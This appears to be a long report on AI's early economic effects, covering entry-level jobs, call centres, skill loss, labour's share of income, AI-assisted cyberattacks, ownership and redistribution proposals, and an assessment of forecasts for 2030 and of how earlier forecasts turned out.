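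Several other causes are possible. *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, questioned the link to AI and raised the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 as one alternative. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result, though the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may fit office jobs poorly. Remote work is another possible cause, because jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home, where it is harder to train beginners. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern in online career profiles and job postings, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in payroll records.

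Education makes more difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is better if graduates are struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if they are struggling because AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

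*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public data and finds a similar decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, relative to older workers. But declines of about the same size followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI, which is another reason for caution. After those recessions, older workers' employment in exposed jobs was falling too, whereas this time it seems to have held steady.

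| Data | Comparison | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls to June 2026 | Most and least exposed fifths of occupations | 18 points lower |
| ADP payrolls, adjusted for education | Same | 9 points lower |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | Same | 2 points lower (13 in ADP's data for those years) |
| Quarterly public records to the end of 2025 | Exposed and other industries, relative to older workers | 16% lower |
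| Monthly household survey to September 2026 | Exposed and other occupations, relative to older workers | 12% or 2% lower, depending on the method |

ADP's customers include few very small firms, which may help explain why its figures are larger than those in the government's community survey. The monthly survey includes too few young people in each occupation to resolve the difference.

Unemployment figures show even less change. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with similar groups. Young people's employment in exposed jobs can fall without raising their unemployment, because a graduate who can't get an office job may take another kind of job. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Federal Reserve found that employment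 in exposed occupations fell only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on overall unemployment was slight. It has probably become harder for young people to enter exposed jobs, since both private and public data point that way, but it is unclear how much harder, and AI may be only one of the causes.

### Call centres

Call centres are a simpler case, because answering routine questions is one of the things chatbots do best. Worldwide call-centre employment grew for more than a decade to a peak in December 2023 and has since fallen 5.3%, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less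 pay.

But in the Philippines, one of the world's largest providers of call centres, the industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, including those in other outsourced office work (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Chatbots may be taking over the simple calls while companies move the rest to cheaper countries, in which case rich countries' statistics would overstate the effect of AI.

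### Skills when help is always available

If employers hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn to do the work well enough to check what AI produces. People with jobs may also learn less or lose skills they already have.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues describe a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than other students on maths practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, so the effect depends on how people use AI as well as on whether they have it.

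Experienced workers may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

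Losing a skill matters most when an AI service fails, when its owner withdraws it, or when someone has to notice its mistakes. Statistics will be slow to show any general decline in skills, because the main international measure, the OECD's survey of adult skills, collected its latest data in 2022 and 2023, about ten years after the previous round.

### Labour's share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. According to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. One would expect labour's share to fall if AI were replacing workers and its owners were keeping the gains.

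But the share had been falling gradually since about 2000. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, earlier automation and the growth of very profitable large companies. More recently, prices have risen faster than wages, which raises profits if other costs don't rise as fast.

Building data centres can also lower labour's share of gross income without AI replacing anyone. Gross income includes money that only covers the wear on equipment, and AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Suppose a country has a gross income of 100, of which 50 is wages. If new data centres earn an extra 1, just enough to cover the wear on their chips, labour's share falls to 50 / 101, or 49.5%, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. According to Lichtenberg, American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion (2.1% of GDP) above its 2022 level, so the effect could be large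 enough to matter.

Studies of pay have found little change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, though their data leave out bonuses and company shares. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used Danish records to rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. In RFBerlin's research summary of the same title, Humlum warns that headline figures don't show how much people's tasks have already changed. The evidence that AI has reduced labour's share of income by replacing workers is therefore weak. It would be stronger if the share had fallen most in the industries that use AI most, and if the share stayed low after statisticians revised their first estimates.

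### Cheaper attacks

Cheap AI also helps criminals, because an agent that can find and fix a fault in a program has most of the skills needed to exploit it. Price matters especially in crime that relies on many attempts. Suppose one attempted break-in in 1,000 succeeds and earns the attacker $20,000. If each attempt takes $100 worth of work, 1,000 attempts cost $100,000 and the attacker loses money. If an agent makes each attempt for $1, the attacker makes a profit of $19,000 at the same success rate. Small organisations that were once not worth attacking become targets.

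In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

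Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October's total would be about eight times the spring level. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

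Breach reports are an imperfect count of attacks. Some victims never notice a break-in and others don't report it, while a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead to dozens of reports. Investigators often have to guess whether an attacker used AI, and Nippon.com describes many of the Japanese cases as only "probably" involving it. Still, three governments reported a similar rise within a few weeks, which makes a real increase likely.

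### Many users, few owners

Well over a billion people use AI, but only a few companies own the best models, and only a few design the chips or own the large data centres that run them. Selling shares to the public spreads ownership more than control. Anyone could buy Anthropic's shares when it went public in November 2026, but public shareholders have almost no say in how it is run. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), a trust elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Share ownership is also very unequal, with the richest tenth of American households owning well over 80% of all household-held shares, according to Federal Reserve data.

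Users get much of the benefit of AI, even though its ownership is narrow. Competition has pushed prices down, and Americans value generative AI at far more than AI companies earn from them. National income leaves out most of that value, because many people use the tools free. If a free chatbot helps someone write a will, GDP may fall, since she no longer pays a lawyer. Official statistics can therefore make AI's benefits look both smaller and more unequal than they are. They are also a poor guide to power, because income figures don't show who can set the terms of access or cut someone off.

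### Proposals for sharing the gains

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, but he also expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He thinks people will adopt "a new social contract" through gradual changes over a few decades. But he doesn't say what the contract's terms would be or why the owners of the machines would agree to it.

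On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he suggested that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. This is the same idea as the "compute budget" in *Three Observations*. It would directly help people who have ideas but can't afford an agent to work on them.

However, it would be worth very little as a replacement for wages at present prices. Suppose people received computing capacity worth $1 trillion a year, about what Li and Bye project for the leading developers' total yearly revenue at the end of 2027. Divided among 8.5 billion people, that is about $118 each. Each share would also lose value as computing gets cheaper, unless the amount of computing grew fast enough to compensate.

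Other proposals would share money or ownership. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider a world where AI and robots can do nearly all work, so most income goes to the owners of capital. They sort the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over that capital. The table starts with the proposals that give the least control.

| Proposal | What people would get | Main objection |
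|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | The owners could stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments from the government | The government could stop paying once it no longer needs people's work |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | Politicians would control the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | People might sell them or invest badly |
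| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines that each owner could shut down | Accidents or sabotage could disable vital equipment |

Governments could also provide universal basic services, such as free housing and food. People would have less choice than with cash, because officials would decide what they need.

The case for giving people capital is partly historical. Workers gained political power after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed them and they could strike. If machines did all the work, people who depended on a basic income could not threaten to strike. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people who earn little from work, especially the elderly. But the elderly can vote, and most of their relatives work and pay taxes. Nobody knows whether this support would last if most voters depended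 on it.

American politicians have already taken up one version. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy on AI companies, payable to the government in shares, and President Trump also showed interest in public ownership, according to the magazine Prospect. Trump and Altman later indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary scheme. Supporters of a compulsory levy, writing for the LPE Project, object that companies would negotiate such a scheme in private and probably hand over shares without votes, which would give the public some income but no control. The main drawback of a compulsory levy is that investors who expect to lose half of a company may put less money into building it.

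Windfall Trust observes that support for redistribution is growing quickly even though AI's measured economic effects are still small. One argument for acting early is that a government can buy or claim shares more cheaply before they become very valuable. But most of these plans would benefit only one country's citizens. A sovereign wealth fund can buy shares in foreign companies, as Norway's does, so a country doesn't need an AI industry to receive part of the profits. It does need money to invest, and the countries where people have the least access to AI usually have little to spare.

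## Forecasts for 2030 and how earlier ones turned out

Official statistics describe the economy of a few months ago, so anyone planning for 2030 also needs forecasts. Some forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, others about how much people will use it, and others about its effects on growth or jobs. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. Hinton, for example, was broadly right that AI would learn to read medical scans but wrong about how this would affect radiologists' jobs.

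### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has surveyed a panel about AI roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions, as did 60 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics.

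Each question specifies how the institute will determine the answer. For an event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The institute pays people for taking part and adds prizes for accuracy. It uses scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they really believe. The best-known rule of this kind is the Brier score:

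penalty = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance can expect an average penalty of 0.24 if she says 60%, but 0.33 if she says 90%.

Experts who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, which hardly changed the results.

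### What the panel expects

The table shows the median expert's forecasts for 2030, made in the second half of 2025.

| United States unless noted | Kind of forecast | Starting point | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | Use | 4.1% | 18% |
| Electricity used to train and run AI | Use | 1% | 7% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | Use | 6% | 15% |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | Use | Not given | 20% |
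| Best AI score on FrontierMath (worldwide) | Capability | 19% | 75% |
| Growth in white-collar jobs from January 2025 | Effect | 6.8% on recent trend | 2% |

If 18% of work hours involved AI, the average person working a 40-hour week would use it for about seven hours. A quarter of the experts expected 9% or less, and a quarter expected 30% or more. About half of the overall spread came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

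The 18% may be too low because the institute showed panelists an outdated starting point of 2%. A later version of the same study put the share at 4.1% in November 2024, within a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The median expert had forecast 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a small prediction market. By the revised estimate, AI use reached the 2025 forecast a year early.

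The median expert's electricity forecast implies that growth in computing will slow. The United States uses about 477 gigawatts on average, so the forecast of 7% is about 33 gigawatts. On the 2.6-fold growth path described earlier, AI chips worldwide would need about 200 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If the United States still had 72% of them, its chips would need about 144 gigawatts, more than four times the forecast.

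The public expected less progress than the experts did on most questions, with median forecasts of 10% for work hours and 50% for FrontierMath. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers, so profession does not explain why experts disagree.

Panelists in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The corresponding year was 2033 for superforecasters and 2031 for the public. Such valuations would be imperfect evidence that a few people can carry out a large idea, because they depend on investors' hopes as well as on what a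 company has achieved.

By the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters had become somewhat more confident that AI would have very large effects by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if they do, expected that to happen in 2050. The leaders of AI companies expect AGI far sooner, but this definition is demanding because AI has to reach that level in every mainly non-physical occupation.

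### Economists on growth and jobs

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance that the world of 2030 would best match a "moderate" scenario, in which AI completes programming tasks that take a person five days and robots do basic jobs at home. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

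Despite this, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts. After five years, the extra half a point would make the economy only about 2.5% larger than those forecasts imply. The economists' reasons for not expecting faster growth included the slow spread of earlier technologies, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population.

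Their forecasts for the rapid scenario are harder to accept. The median economist expected long-run growth of only 3.5% a year in that scenario, about the same as in the 1990s. In the growth models described earlier, growth is usually much faster once machines can do nearly all physical and mental work. The economists may expect politics, land or energy to hold the economy back, or they may have struggled to imagine a world so different from today's. They were also unsure, with an 80% interval for growth in 2050 from 1% to 7%.

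They expected larger changes in work and wealth. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline. The richest tenth of Americans would own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030.

### What OpenAI tells investors

Companies' own projections are less neutral, because high numbers help them raise money. Early in 2025 OpenAI expected 2 billion weekly users by 2030, according to The Decoder. By April 2026 it was telling investors 2.75 billion, about a third of the world's population, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Reaching that from 1.2 billion in September 2026 would require growth of a little over 20% a year. The target is plausible, because growth in the previous year was much faster.

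Far fewer people would pay. According to ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports*, OpenAI projected that 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users would subscribe, or less than 3% of the world's population. Nearly all other users would use a free version, partly funded by advertising. OpenAI expects $100 billion from advertisements in 2030, or about $36 per weekly user. At 2026 prices, that would pay for a great many chatbot answers but few long tasks by an agent. So even OpenAI doesn't project that most people will pay for an agent, though such tasks could become cheap enough to include in the free version.

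OpenAI also projected total revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The investment research firm Sacra cites a report that the company expects to spend $278 billion more from 2026 to 2030 than it takes in. OpenAI therefore needs investors to believe the projections. If they do, their money pays for much of the computing that could help make the projections come true.

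### Scenarios from the OECD and AI 2027

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures, in which progress stalls at the level of late 2025, slows down, continues or accelerates. The working paper, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes all four as plausible and gives no probabilities. If progress slows, AI in 2030 would do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI would do many digital jobs that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI would match or surpass people at mental work.

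The scenarios use evidence up to October 2025. AI has not stalled completely at its 2025 level since then. Agents can often do a day's programming or more, so in software they have already roughly reached the level the "slows" scenario describes for 2030. All four scenarios are mainly about capability, and even in the first, people keep finding new uses for existing AI.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a smaller one, 2027 is the most likely year, but by their estimate superintelligence will probably arrive after it.

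They have revised their dates several times. In January 2026 they expected AI to be able to program autonomously in the early 2030s and to become superintelligent around 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his own date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

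By November the forecast dates were again close to those in the original story. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

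METR's estimate of that speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and its figure for AI's share was a guess. The forecasters' own model had also performed badly, as less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now inferred. The revision is a reason to take very fast progress seriously, but dates that move by years within ten months are too unstable to plan around. The forecast is also mainly about what AI will be able to do, rather than how much people will use it.

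### The dated claims in "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman wrote in a June 2025 essay that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year, that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

**The forecast about agents in 2025 was right for programming.** The first claim partly described what had already happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) noted that Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. Few people regularly used agents to order food or book travel. Late that year, the best agent succeeded on freelance projects only 2.5% of the time.

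The forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 was right. AI solved open problems in mathematics and physics that year. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

**It is too early to score Altman's claim about robots in 2027.** The claim is also too vague to score strictly, since factory robots have done real-world tasks for decades. If Altman meant robots that can take on unfamiliar jobs in ordinary homes, the rapid progress of autumn 2026 made some success in 2027 more likely, though far from certain.

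Altman was less accurate about adoption, since ChatGPT reached only about half the share of the world's population that he had thought possible by October 2026. His estimate that prices fall tenfold a year has held up reasonably well for a fixed level of performance.

### Other forecasts that we can now check

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress for a survey by the AI Digest, an educational website. Most worked in AI or had studied it. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

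| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts forecast only about half the actual revenue. Part of the error came from starting with an outdated figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

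Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the measurable parts of their scenario, *AI 2027*, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. They graded their own work, but they published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

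OpenAI has underestimated its own sales too. In early 2025, it projected revenue of $29 billion for 2026. Sacra estimates that revenue was $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and was running at a yearly rate of $40 billion in July. Even if sales stayed at July's rate for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about $32 billion. Advertising is the exception, since OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from it in 2026 but the yearly rate was only $1 billion by August.

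The market research company Forrester (2025) predicted that businesses would put off a quarter of their planned AI spending from 2026 to 2027. Nobody can check this directly without knowing what businesses had planned. Many businesses switched to cheaper models during the year, but OpenAI's business revenue was growing quickly in August, so a general pullback in AI spending seems unlikely.

The expert panel has been too cautious about capability. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. AI met this standard in 2026, 14 years before the deadline. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 81%.

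In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos while the survey was still open. The same experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. If task length kept doubling every 5.5 months, AI would go from 3.1 hours to eight in less than eight months. Superforecasters, whose forecast for eight hours was 2028, were probably closer.

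AI researchers' forecasts have moved in the same direction. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys held a year apart, according to Sarma and colleagues. The event hasn't happened, so the first survey's date could still be right, but the change suggests that progress was probably faster than researchers expected.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not an independent judge. People are also more likely to remember an old forecast if it came true.

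### Which way the errors run

People often say that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its economic effects. The record supports the claim about capabilities for experts in general. Enthusiasts' forecasts have been closer, though they were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others.

How well forecasts of AI's economic effects have held up depends on which effects are counted. Nearly everyone underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. But revenue measures spending, and a firm can pay for AI long before it benefits much from it. A few heavy users can also raise revenue while most people use the free version, which could explain why revenue beat forecasts while the number of ChatGPT users fell short of Altman's. Forecasts of wider changes, such as Hinton's about radiologists and the survey's about public concern, have more often been too early. There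 is less evidence for this, because most forecasts about jobs and growth that give a date are for 2030 or later.

Most of the scored forecasts also cover only one or two years. Many of the forecasters read the same research and know one another, so their errors are not independent. A good one-year record does not show who is right about 2030. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later.
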